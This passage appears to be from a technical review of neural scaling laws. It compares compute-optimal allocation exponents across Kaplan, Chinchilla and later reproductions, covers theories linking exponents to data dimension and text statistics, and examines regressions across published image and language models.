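Kaplan et al.'s raw data are not public, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), so no one can simply refit their results. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues instead repeated the experiment in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They trained Transformers of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. OpenWebText2 resembles Kaplan et al.'s data, and RefinedWeb resembles about half of Chinchilla's. Over 900 training runs, they first matched Kaplan et al.'s batch size, warm-up and learning-rate schedule, and then introduced changes one by one.

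| Setup | Allocation exponent, RefinedWeb | Allocation exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best model size predicted for Chinchilla's budget (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan et al.'s setup | 0.835 | 0.864 | about 3 trillion |
| Output-layer compute counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each budget as well | 0.571 | 0.574 | 183 billion |
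| Batch size and optimiser tuned by model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion |

The last row builds on the shorter warm-up without the decay, so the decay is a side test and not a step towards the final result.

The output layer turns the network's last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Porian and colleagues suggest that Kaplan et al. left this layer's computation out of their count because it shared its parameters with the embedding table. Looking up a token in that table takes almost no computation, but scoring all 50,257 tokens takes a great deal. Including the output layer multiplies the count by about 17 for the network with 2 layers and a width of 128, but adds only 5% for the network with 48 layers. Omitting it is largely the same error that Pearce and Song identified, and correcting it lowered the allocation exponent by 0.13 to 0.17.

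Kaplan et al. used the same warm-up of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio usually associated with Chinchilla, any model with fewer than 79 million parameters should have finished training before its warm-up ended. Small models needed extra tokens to get past the warm-up, so the best amount of data looked too large at small budgets. As a result, the best amount of data appeared to grow more slowly with compute, and the best model size appeared to grow faster. When Porian and colleagues set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters, the exponent for model size fell by another 0.10.

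Batch size was the remaining problem. With 524,288 tokens per batch, a model with 10 million parameters reaches 20 tokens per parameter in fewer than 400 updates. Porian and colleagues searched for the best batch size and learning rate on models of up to 108 million parameters and extrapolated the trends to larger ones. The resulting batches ranged from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to about 1.3 million for the largest, while the learning rate fell as models grew. Small batches also required a change to the optimiser, AdamW, which scales each parameter's updates using a running average of its squared gradients. This average is noisy when batches are small, and the usual setting discounts past values too quickly.

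Under Kaplan et al.'s setup, the best number of tokens per parameter ranged from 8 to 1,536 across compute budgets on RefinedWeb. After all the corrections, it stayed between 14 and 16.

In a further experiment, Porian and colleagues kept their tuned batch sizes but went back to the old compute count and the long warm-up. They got an exponent of 0.717, close to the published 0.73. This suggests that Kaplan et al.'s batch correction dealt with one of the three problems and left the other two.

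Porian and colleagues tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, which might favour that ratio and partly explain why their final result matches Chinchilla. They estimate from their tuning runs that this effect is small. The match is also somewhat more credible because the settings they tuned on RefinedWeb gave nearly the same exponent on OpenWebText2.

### The learning-rate explanation

Hoffmann et al. attributed the disagreement to how the learning rate was scheduled. The learning rate usually declines toward the end of a training run, and the loss drops noticeably as it does. Kaplan et al. planned this decline over 131 billion tokens for every run and took their results for shorter training from partway through these runs, when the rate was still high. Hoffmann et al. therefore planned a separate decline for each amount of training.

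The description is accurate. In the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, the best run at every budget used fewer than 10 billion tokens, and the schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5% by then. But this had little effect on allocation. Matching the learning-rate decay to each budget moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the tuned runs reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate.

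Pearce and Song's experiments with tiny models support the same conclusion. The allocation exponent was 0.46 with one learning-rate schedule per model, as in Kaplan et al., and 0.49 with a separate schedule for each of six training budgets, as in Hoffmann et al. This difference is in the wrong direction to explain why Kaplan et al.'s exponent was higher than Hoffmann et al.'s. The size of the learning rate mattered more than its decay. The exponent was 0.58 when every model used the same rate and 0.49 when each used its best rate.

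The hypothesis fits the results better if it is read broadly to cover the whole learning-rate schedule, including the warm-up, since shortening the warm-up lowered the exponent by 0.10. Porian and colleagues discuss this reading but reject it, because the figure that Hoffmann et al. offered as evidence varied only the learning rate's decline and kept the warm-up fixed.

Kaplan et al. also tested learning-rate schedules, on a model with 3 million parameters. The choice of schedule hardly affected the final loss, provided that the schedule included a warm-up and a final decline and the total of the learning rates over the run was large enough. But the test compared complete, long runs, so it could not show how the schedule affects a loss measured before a run ends.

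### What the corrections do to the loss exponent

Porian and colleagues found that the curve of lowest loss against compute was nearly the same for Kaplan et al.'s setup and the fully tuned setup, even though the corrections between them lowered the allocation exponent from 0.84 to 0.50.

Two kinds of error pushed the slope of the loss curve in opposite directions and cancelled. The long warm-up and the large batches each raised the loss by up to 0.5 at small compute budgets and hardly at all at large ones, which makes the curve too steep. An extra 0.5 at the low end would add about 0.012 to the slope over the range of budgets tested. Ignoring the output layer understates the compute used by small runs, which stretches the curve to the left and makes it too shallow. Porian and colleagues say the cancellation may be a coincidence.

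For the tuned runs they fitted

L = 2.01 + 128.93/C^0.106

and remark that the exponent is about twice Kaplan et al.'s. But it describes only the loss above the floor. Over the budgets they tested, from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP, a pure power law through the ends of this curve would have an exponent of 0.049, practically the same as the published 0.050. Two more measurements at low budgets changed the fitted floor to 1.68 and the exponent to 0.092, yet the equivalent pure power law still has an exponent of 0.050.

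This result makes the part of Pearce and Song's reconciliation that concerns loss less secure. Over the same budgets, the original Chinchilla formula implies a slope of 0.082 for total compute, far steeper than the 0.049 that Porian and colleagues measured with full counting and careful tuning. Their tuned runs did not decay the learning rate. Decay would have helped most at the largest budgets, but lowering the loss there by 3% would add only 0.004 to the slope. The text and tokenisers also differ. Still, the simplest reading is that the loss predicted by the Chinchilla formula falls too steeply when extrapolated to very small budgets. In that case, part of the remaining difference in loss exponents comes from that formula, not from a mistake in Kaplan et al.

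Kaplan et al.'s other two loss exponents depend on fewer of these choices. The exponent for parameters comes from runs of 250,000 steps, so a warm-up of 3,000 steps can hardly have affected it, and parameter counting is the main concern. The exponent for data comes from a single network, so parameter counting cannot have changed it, but the warm-up may have affected the run on the smallest dataset, which had 22 million tokens. Kaplan et al.'s formula for the earliest step at which overfitting should end a run gives roughly 1,700 steps for that dataset, well before the warm-up ends. If the run stopped that early, its loss was probably too high, making the exponent of 0.095 slightly too large.

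### Is the allocation exponent constant?

Newer studies question whether a single allocation exponent exists, even when the counting and tuning are sound. Videau and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and data directly from measured losses in the Farseer collection, without assuming a formula. The best number of tokens per parameter fell as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.14 to 0.15, which corresponds to an allocation exponent of about 0.57. On their own grid of runs, their fitted formula gives about 0.46, which means the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute. Both sets of runs used batch sizes and learning rates chosen for each model size and amount of data, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction of the trend depends on the data and the architecture.

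Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, offer a theoretical reason why the exponent might change with scale. They treat the loss above the floor as a sum of power laws with different exponents, which could arise, for example, when a training set mixes web text, code and mathematics. The terms with larger exponents shrink faster, so those with smaller exponents dominate at large scale. This happens separately for parameters and for data, so the best split of compute between them shifts unless the two effects cancel. They also show mathematically how to separate this real shift from the apparent one caused by keeping training settings fixed across scales.

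They tested the idea on 245 of Hoffmann et al.'s original Chinchilla runs. Even in this data, small pilot runs alone suggested an allocation exponent of 0.67, close to Kaplan et al.'s value. Two corrections for scale lowered the exponent to 0.56 and 0.53, and reduced the excess loss from choosing the wrong model size at high compute by 57% and 76%, respectively.

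## Do the task, the metric and the architecture set the exponent?

The disputes over Kaplan et al. (2020) concern only language models. Hestness et al. (2017) found a wider gap between tasks, with error falling with an exponent of about 0.3 in image classification and less than 0.1 in language modelling. Hestness and colleagues attributed this gap to the task, but the image and language experiments also used different error measures and kinds of network, either of which could change the exponent.

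### What the metric changes

The 2017 team scored the same image classifiers in three ways, which isolates the effect of the metric. Top-1 error fell with an exponent of 0.309 in the number of images, and top-5 error with an exponent of 0.488. Combining the two laws removes the amount of data:

top-5 error ∝ (top-1 error)^(0.488/0.309) = (top-1 error)^1.58

When top-1 error halves, top-5 error falls to a third of its previous value. For example, a classifier with a top-1 error of 40% and a top-5 error of 18% would move to 20% and 6%. The networks and photographs are the same for both metrics, but halving top-1 error takes about nine times as many images, while halving top-5 error takes about four times as many.

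Hestness and colleagues expected top-5 error to fall at least as quickly as top-1 error, because it is the more lenient test, but it fell significantly faster. In the example, the correct class is outside the top five in 45% of top-1 mistakes at the start and only 30% at the end. So as the classifiers improved, a larger share of their remaining top-1 mistakes had the correct class in the top five.

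If one error measure is proportional to the pth power of another, its scaling exponent is p times as large. Cross-entropy and error rate have no fixed relation of this kind, because either can change without the other. An error rate also can't exceed 100%, while cross-entropy has no upper limit.

Images and text also have different loss floors. For text, the floor can make up most of the loss, which makes the exponent of a pure power law small. The Chinchilla formula has a separate term for the floor, and its exponent for data is 0.28 to 0.37, about the same as the 0.350 for cross-entropy in the 2017 image runs. Part of the gap between images and text therefore comes from the formula. This comparison favours text, though, because adding a floor term to the image fit would raise its exponent too.

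### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed a way to predict the exponent for parameters from the data. Suppose a model has to learn a smooth function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1. A simple learner cuts this d-dimensional cube into small cubes of side s and stores one value for each, so it needs

N = s^(−d)

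values. Within a small cube the function changes by an amount proportional to s, so the squared error is proportional to s², or N^(−2/d). A better learner fits a sloping plane in each small cube instead of a constant. Its error is then proportional to s² and its squared error to s⁴, which gives

loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, compute piecewise linear functions. Their predicted exponent for parameters is therefore 4/d. The same exponent applies to cross-entropy, because the excess loss grows with the square of the error when the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones.

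Here d is the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of independent ways in which examples vary that matter for the task. Photographs of one object that differ only in camera angle and brightness have a low intrinsic dimension however many pixels they contain. The predicted exponent is 0.5 when d = 8 and 0.08 when d = 50. A high dimension slows improvement because making the small cubes half as wide takes 2^d times as many parameters.

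Sharma and Kaplan describe the theory as conjectural and 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent. A function with a simple structure can be easier to learn than other functions of the same dimension. If it is a sum of two separate functions, one with three inputs and one with six, a network can learn each part on its own. The six-input part then sets the exponent, so the relevant dimension is six, not nine.

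Their main test used artificial data. A "teacher" network with random parameters computed outputs from 2 to 19 inputs, and "student" networks of various sizes learned to imitate it from unlimited examples. The team measured d separately by comparing each example's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in a trained student's last hidden layer. The median ratio of the second distance to the first falls from 1.41 in two dimensions to 1.014 in 50, so these distances can be used to estimate d. The measured dimension was close to 4 divided by the exponent, as the theory predicts. Students of the summed functions also behaved as expected.

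The same setup provides a controlled test of how the metric affects the exponent. When the loss is the pth power of the error, the theory predicts an exponent of 2p/d. For a teacher with d of about 7, this gives 0.29 for the absolute error (p = 1) and 0.57 for the squared error (p = 2). The measured exponents grew in proportion to p, as predicted.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Sharma and Kaplan trained small convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small photographs in ten classes) and found that 4/d matched the exponent quite well. But even the smallest networks did better on their training images than on new ones, so limited data was already affecting the loss. The power law was less clear on three other small image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the exponents for error rate and cross-entropy were very close, which suggests that switching between those two measures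 changes the exponent less than switching from top-1 to top-5 does.

The theory has hardly been tested on language. It implies a dimension of about 53 from Kaplan et al.'s exponent of 0.076 for parameters, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. This is consistent with 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, but any exponent above 0.044 would be too. Their measuring method is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions, where it usually gives values that are too low. When they used tokens from a single passage instead of many texts, they found a dimension of only about 7. They suspect that no single dimension describes text well.

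Another problem with the comparison is that the theory describes the part of the cross-entropy above the floor, while 0.076 describes the whole loss. The matching Chinchilla exponent, 0.34, implies a dimension of about 12, which is even further from 90.

### Variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the argument to dataset size and distinguished two situations in which loss can fall.

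In resolution-limited scaling, the model is large enough to fit all its training data, and more data fills the gaps between examples. The distance from a new example to its nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the exponent is again proportional to 1/d. The same holds for parameters when data is plentiful.

In variance-limited scaling, the amount of data, D, is already far larger than the model needs. More data then only reduces the random variation from one training set to another, which shrinks as 1/D for any smooth loss, so the exponent is 1 whatever the data or the architecture. A similar argument for very wide networks on small datasets gives an exponent of 1 in the width, or about 0.5 in the number of parameters. Bahri and colleagues confirmed the data exponent using networks with around 1,000 parameters and the width exponent using datasets of around 100 examples.

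The 2017 exponents are resolution-limited, because the team chose a large enough network for each amount of data. Their fixed-size translation networks had exponents of 0.30 and 0.36, far below the variance-limited value of 1. Those networks had 17 and 48 million parameters and at most 130 million tokens, which is not a large excess of data. The team also measured an error rate, which isn't a smooth loss.

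The theory predicts that an exponent should depend more on the inputs than on the labels, and Bahri and colleagues tested this on photographs. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones changed the loss but not the exponent for data. Adding random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 strongly affected the exponent. So the number of classes probably does not explain why ImageNet gave 0.3. However, the exact value of 4/d fitted real photographs less clearly than the artificial data.

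### An exponent derived from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) present a more successful theory for language, based on properties of the text. They argue that more data helps a model mainly by letting it use words further back in the text. Their theory needs two measurements.

One measurement is how strongly tokens n positions apart are related. The team compared how often each pair of tokens occurs at that distance with how often it would by chance, and took the strength of the dominant pattern in the differences. This strength falls roughly as n^(−β). The other measurement is how uncertain the next token is given the n tokens before it. This uncertainty falls towards a floor as n grows, and the gap above the floor shrinks roughly as n^(−γ).

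With D training tokens, the random error in the pair counts is proportional to 1/√D, as in the coin example. A model can detect a relation at distance n only if it is stronger than this noise. The longest usable distance is therefore

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its loss above the floor depends only on n* and falls as

(n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

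The exponent for data is γ/(2β), with nothing left to adjust to the learning curve.

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On WikiText, ten times more data should extend the usable distance 3.4-fold and lower the loss by 28%. The learning curves of Transformers trained from scratch agreed with the predictions on both datasets. In a more detailed test, Cagnetta and colleagues used the two measured exponents to rescale the loss curves for predictions from different numbers of preceding tokens. The rescaled curves nearly coincided, as the theory predicts.

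The agreement has limits. The team estimated γ from the losses of trained models, because counting long sequences directly would take far too much text. The prediction therefore isn't completely independent of the models it describes, although other kinds of model gave consistent values. The usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models read contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. On WikiText, the correlation between tokens also decays at a different rate beyond about 32 positions, so under the theory the exponent could change with more data. Long-range structure in text may not even be necessary for a power law, because Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov found power laws for models trained on random walks on graphs.

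Both predictions are higher than the published exponents of 0.095 for web pages and 0.066 to 0.070 for the Billion Word dataset. Cagnetta and colleagues did not test those texts, but their theory suggests one reason the Billion Word values are low. The dataset's sentences are shuffled, so once a model can use the whole sentence, more data no longer extends the usable distance.

### Larger image datasets

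The image exponents of 2017 came from at most 800,000 photographs and a pure power law. Later studies used more data and richer formulas. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied data and model size together on six image datasets and three text datasets. On ImageNet they used about 19,000 to 1.2 million photographs and networks with about 6,000 to 25.5 million parameters. Their formula begins with the familiar sum,

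e = a/D^α + b/N^β + c

and then adds a limit at the level of random guessing:

error = guessing error × e / √(e² + η²)

The error equals the guessing level when e is much larger than the constant η, and is proportional to the sum when e is much smaller. A single formula therefore covers all three regions that Hestness and colleagues sketched. They had to leave out their smallest datasets to fit a straight line.

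The formula predicted results on ImageNet to within 5% on average from networks with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the images. Rosenfeld et al. kept the training settings fixed at every scale, whereas Hestness et al. retuned theirs. Sharma and Kaplan quote an exponent of about 0.5 from Rosenfeld et al. for how the error rate on CIFAR-10 falls with parameters. That exponent and the 0.309 describe different inputs and datasets, so the difference between them is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

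Results only slightly better than guessing may also have affected the 2017 exponent. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on artificial points in 100 dimensions, with 20% of the labels flipped. Its error stayed near the guessing level at first, then fell quickly before settling into a power law. The 2017 fit started at about 25 images per class, where guessing ended, so it may include some results from a similar fast drop before the power law.

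Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, worked at a much larger scale. They trained Transformers with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion photographs with automatically assigned labels, and then tested them on ImageNet in two ways. In fine-tuning, the whole network trains further on ImageNet. In the 10-shot test, the network stays fixed and a simple classifier learns from its outputs, using ten labelled images per class. The formula for the best error at each amount of compute is

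error = floor + k × (compute + shift)^(−exponent)

The shift keeps the error finite as compute approaches zero. *Scaling Vision Transformers* gives an exponent of 0.35 with an error floor of 9% for fine-tuning, and 0.32 with a floor of 12% for the 10-shot test. The next table converts these curves into local slopes of the total error. A core-day is one day of computing on one core of Google's TPUv3 chip.

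| Compute, core-days | Fine-tuned error | Local slope | 10-shot error | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.26 | 67% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 14% | 0.13 | 26% | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.04 | 15% | 0.07 |

The slopes differ between the 10-shot and fine-tuning tests, even though both use top-1 error and the same networks. The apparent advantage of larger networks also depends on the test. The smallest network had to be trained on nearly 100 times as many images as a much larger one to match it on the 10-shot test, but only about 20 times as many to match it after fine-tuning.

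Whether larger datasets gave steeper or flatter curves than in 2017 depends on what the exponent describes. For total error, the curve was flatter. In the 10-shot test, one large network reached an error of 27% with 30 million photographs and 19% with the larger collections. The slope in data is 0.15 if the 19% required 300 million photographs and 0.08 if it required 3 billion, compared with 0.309 in 2017. However, this network had a fixed size and had to transfer what it learned to a different dataset. The largest networks still improved between 1 billion and 3 billion photographs, while the smallest gained nothing from more data.

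The error above the floor fell faster. The exponents of 0.32 and 0.35 are for compute. If the error follows a Chinchilla-type formula with equal exponents for parameters and data, each of these would be twice the compute exponent, or 0.64 to 0.70. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) reports a data exponent of about 0.65 ± 0.06 for vision Transformers trained on a collection of about 3 billion photographs, and notes that this agrees with arguments based on dividing up the input space. Under the 4/d rule, an exponent of 0.65 corresponds to about six dimensions.

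Measured above the floor, image classifiers still improve faster with data than language models do. The data exponent is about 0.65 for these image classifiers and 0.28 to 0.37 in the Chinchilla fits. They differ by a factor of about two, whereas the cross-entropy exponents of 2017 differed by a factor of five. However, the image figure is for transfer to new tasks, and much of it is based on error rates rather than cross-entropy.

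### Does architecture only shift the curve?

Hestness and colleagues found that quite different networks had almost the same exponent on the same task, and concluded that architecture only shifts the curve. For example, four-layer LSTMs had a loss about 1.5% higher than two-layer LSTMs at every amount of data. But the networks they compared on text and speech were all recurrent or largely recurrent, and they tested only one family on images.

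Theory allows architecture to affect the exponent in some cases. In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, an architecture changes the exponent only if it finds a lower-dimensional representation of the data. Cagnetta and colleagues expect many deep networks to share an exponent and shallow networks to have a much worse one. Bahri and colleagues found that widening an image network raised its data-scaling exponent until the network reached a critical width, and that depth had less effect.

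Kaplan et al.'s comparison of LSTMs and Transformers appears to support the 2017 claim. Sharma and Kaplan summarise it as showing that the two losses differed by a constant factor over a large range of N. But these losses are averages over all tokens, which obscures the LSTMs' weakness late in the context.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025, contradicts the claim for this pair of architectures. It compares one-layer LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters with Transformers of up to 29 million, all trained on the same web text, with the learning rate tuned separately for each architecture. It then subtracts a loss floor of 1.9 from every result and fits a power law to the lowest loss at each amount of compute above 10^16 FLOP. The table compares the exponents in the paper's 2026 revision with those of 2017.

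| Comparison | Input and loss | Exponents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two speech designs (2017) | data, total error | 0.296 and 0.299 | 1% |
| Basic gradient descent and Adam, characters (2017) | data, total loss | 0.0936 and 0.0954 | 2% |
| LSTM and RHN, words (2017) | data, total loss | 0.066 and 0.070 (appendix) | 6% |
| Early and modern Transformer | compute, loss above 1.9 | 0.089 and 0.093 | 4% |
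| LSTM and modern Transformer | compute, loss above 1.9 | 0.067 and 0.093 | 39% |

The 2017 claim holds for most of these changes. Several years of improvements to the Transformer, including new activation functions and ways of encoding position, hardly changed its exponent, and neither did the choice between Adam and basic gradient descent. Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer did change the exponent, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it.

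The figure of 29 probably relies on some extrapolation. By the 6ND approximation, the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP, but the fitted LSTM curve reaches 2.5 only at around 8 × 10^17 FLOP.

Part of the conflict with Kaplan et al. comes from the formula, which subtracts the same floor from both architectures' losses. If an LSTM's total loss is always a fixed percentage higher than a Transformer's, this subtraction makes the LSTM's exponent smaller than the Transformer's. In the new fits, the LSTM's total loss is 12% higher at 10^16 FLOP. Had it stayed 12% higher up to 10^17, the LSTM's exponent would have been about 0.086. The formula therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the difference between the LSTM's 0.067 and the Transformer's 0.093. The rest comes from the gap in total loss, which grew from 12% to 15%.

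The experimental setup may have contributed to that widening. In the largest LSTM, the embedding table held about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, compared with about 12.9 million of 29 million in the largest Transformer. Since the table also served as the output layer, the LSTM used nearly all its compute to score tokens and little to process context. However, adding a second layer raised the loss and lowered the exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a margin of only 0.001 for the fitted LSTM exponent, but acknowledges that more thorough tuning might improve how LSTMs scale.

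Other studies also disagree about whether architecture affects the exponent. According to the same paper's review of earlier work, Droppo and Elibol (2021) found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs in models of speech sounds, while Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that architecture had little effect on the exponent in translation.

The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues may explain these results. If more data helps mainly by extending the usable context, two architectures should have the same exponent as long as both can use that context, and different exponents once one of them can't. The 2017 language models read single sentences, which are short enough for an LSTM to retain most of the context. In the newer experiments both architectures read 128 tokens, but the training algorithm adjusted the LSTM using only 32 tokens at a time. That restriction alone could have limited how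 much earlier context the LSTM learned to use, and lowered its exponent.

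## Do regressions across published models measure the same thing?

Nearly all the exponents compared so far come from controlled experiments. Four regressions across other groups' published models give values from 0.04 to 0.25. The regressions use different outcomes and formulas, so most of the values need converting before they can be compared with each other or with the exponents in Hestness et al. (2017) and Kaplan et al. (2020).

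### ImageNet error against compute

Thompson and colleagues fitted the simplest formula, a pure power law, to top-1 error on ImageNet. The 2020 version of their paper covers 51 models and gives an exponent of 0.11, with a standard error of 0.02. The input is the number of operations in a single pass through the network, not training compute. Where a paper reported only the number of parameters, the team estimated the operations from that. Two identical networks have the same value on this measure even if one trained ten times as long, so 0.11 is closer to an exponent for model size than to one for training compute. In the same version, the team also used a cruder measure of training compute, the number of processors times their speed times the training time, which gave an exponent of 0.07 from only 13 models.

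The 2022 update by Thompson and colleagues counts the operations of the whole training process, including any pre-training on other data, for 80 models. The exponent is now 0.082, with a standard error of 0.006, so halving a model's error takes about 4,700 times as much compute. Compute explains 71% of the variation in the logarithm of the error, up from 43%. A regression aimed at the most efficient tenth of the models gives almost the same exponent, 0.084. The hardware measure gives 0.093 from 104 observations, although the paper's data summary lists only 36 ImageNet models with hardware information.

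Both versions also include a regression that adds the year of publication as a stand-in for better algorithms. Adding it left the exponent at 0.11 in the 2020 version but lowered it from 0.082 to 0.065 in the 2022 version, which raises the compute needed to halve the error to about 43,000 times the original amount.

The size of this drop shows how closely compute and year move together in the sample. When a regression leaves out the year, its slope for compute includes part of the yearly progress. At a given compute, the logarithm (base 10) of the error fell by 0.022 per year, and leaving out the year raised the slope by 0.017. Models with ten times as much compute must therefore have appeared about 0.017/0.022, or 0.77, years later on average. In the 2020 sample, the number of operations per pass can hardly have risen with the year.

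The estimates for other tasks use far fewer models and changed more between versions. For object detection (finding and labelling every object in a picture), the exponent on the hardware measure rose from 0.02 with 33 models in 2020 to 0.062 with 20 models in 2022. For question answering, it fell from 0.13 to 0.096.

### A formula with two sigmoids

Erdil and Besiroglu wanted to estimate separate exponents for compute and data. Their dataset of 124 ImageNet models extends the 2020 collection of Thompson and colleagues and includes at most three models from any one paper. They left out re-implementations of older models and networks designed by automated search, which they expected to scale differently.

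Their formula describes top-1 accuracy, P, as a product of two sigmoids:

P = σ(u) × σ(v)

The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Here u measures effective compute and v effective data. With the fitted values,

u = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

v = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Compute and images are expressed as multiples of the 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and 1.28 million images used by AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Because the formula multiplies the two sigmoids, a shortage of either input limits accuracy.

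The link to ordinary scaling laws takes two approximations. When x is large, σ(x) is close to 1 − e^(−x), so

P ≈ (1 − e^(−u)) × (1 − e^(−v)) ≈ 1 − e^(−u) − e^(−v)

The second step drops the product of two small terms. The error is 1 − P, and e^(−0.154 × ln(compute)) is the same as compute^(−0.154). This gives

error ≈ A/compute^0.154 + B/images^0.063

where A and B shrink every year as algorithms improve. The result resembles the Chinchilla formula, with compute in place of the number of parameters and without a loss floor. The interval for the compute exponent runs from 0.075 to 0.229, and the one for the data exponent from 0.038 to 0.089. The table of results labels these intervals 95%, while the note beneath it says 90%.

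The approximation is accurate only when both terms are small, which they are not for early models. For AlexNet's compute and data, the full formula predicts an error of 39%, while the sum of power laws predicts 58%. The exponent of 0.154 is therefore not the rate at which the total error falls. The next table gives that rate, calculated from the full formula with the year held fixed.

| Year and inputs | Predicted error | Sum of power laws | Local slope in compute | Local slope in data |
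|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, AlexNet's compute and data | 39% | 58% | 0.069 | 0.014 |
| 2016, 30 times the compute, same data | 23% | 28% | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| 2021, 10,000 times the compute, 300 million images | 11% | 12% | 0.028 | 0.045 |

In the first two rows, the slope in compute is close to the 0.065 that Thompson and colleagues found with a year trend. The two regressions use overlapping data and largely agree, even though one published exponent is more than twice the other.

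### Improvement over a baseline

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, had an economic question: how much does progress in AI research depend on computing power, and how much on the skill of the researchers? Their outcome is the improvement that each paper made over a baseline. The baseline accuracy, P₀, is the median for the models that other papers of the time used as points of comparison. The improvement is

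ln(P/P₀) + ln((1 − P₀)/(1 − P))

The first term is the logarithm of the proportional gain in accuracy, and the second is the logarithm of the proportional cut in error. The team then regressed the logarithm of this improvement on the logarithm of training compute and the logarithm of a score for the authors' skill. A trained neural network computed that score from the authors' publication records and institutions.

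The coefficient on compute is an elasticity, the percentage change in the improvement associated with a 1% increase in compute. For 96 image classifiers it was 0.111, or 0.140 with a year trend. For 40 object detectors it was 0.246, or 0.253 with a year trend. The standard errors for object detection are around 0.1, so the difference between the two tasks is not statistically clear.

These elasticities aren't loss exponents. Suppose the baseline has an accuracy of 75% and a new model reaches 80%, an improvement of 0.288 in log-odds. With an elasticity of 0.14, doubling the compute raises the improvement by 10%, to 0.317, which lowers the error only from 20% to 19.5%. An error exponent of 0.034 would give the same result. With a baseline closer to the new model, the same elasticity would correspond to an even smaller exponent.

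An appendix to the paper connects its elasticity to scaling laws, but for a different experiment, which multiplies all the compute the field has ever used by a constant. A single group could not observe the resulting exponent by enlarging its own model. In this experiment, each improvement makes later ones easier or harder. Solving the paper's growth equation gives an error exponent of β/(1 − θ), where β is the elasticity and θ describes how strongly existing ideas affect the production of new ones. The appendix gives β alone because of an error in taking the logarithm. With θ = 1/2, the value in the paper's growth illustrations, the exponent would be twice the elasticity, or 0.22 to 0.28 for image classification.

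Besiroglu and colleagues cite both Hestness et al. (2017) and Kaplan et al. (2020) as evidence that error falls as a power law. They note that compute and error roughly follow a power law in their own data, but they do not compare any values.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to text. They collected over 400 models with published results on three standard test sets, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. Of these, 231 had the necessary information on loss, date, parameters and data, and a limit of three models per paper removed about 50 more from the main analysis. The formula is

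L = A/N^α × e^(−a × years) + B/D^β × e^(−b × years)

with separate constants A and B for each test set. The team left out the loss floor because their data could not pin it down, and report that adding one hardly changed the exponents.

The exponent for parameters, α, was 0.068 (interval 0.045 to 0.127), close to the 0.076 in Kaplan et al. The exponent for data, β, was 0.040 (interval 0.023 to 0.062), less than half the 0.095 in Kaplan et al. The interval for β excludes both that value and the 0.066 that Hestness et al. found for word-level language models.

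Even the match for parameters is looser than it appears. The exponent of 0.068 describes the total loss only when the data term is negligible. The data term's exponent is 0.040, so halving that term takes about 34 million times as much data, and in practice it is never negligible. For the smallest models and datasets in the sample, the fitted constants give about 2.5 for the parameter term and 2.2 for the data term on one of the Wikipedia sets. The local slope of the total loss is then about 0.036 in parameters and 0.019 in data.

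Ho and colleagues conclude that the loss falls roughly as C^(−1/20), which would agree with Kaplan et al.'s compute exponent of about 0.05. However, when compute is divided optimally between parameters and data, the exponent is αβ/(α + β), which gives 0.025, or C^(−1/40). A value near 0.05 is roughly the average of α and β, and would apply to compute only if parameters and data could both grow in proportion to it. Even the upper ends of both intervals give a compute exponent of no more than 0.042.

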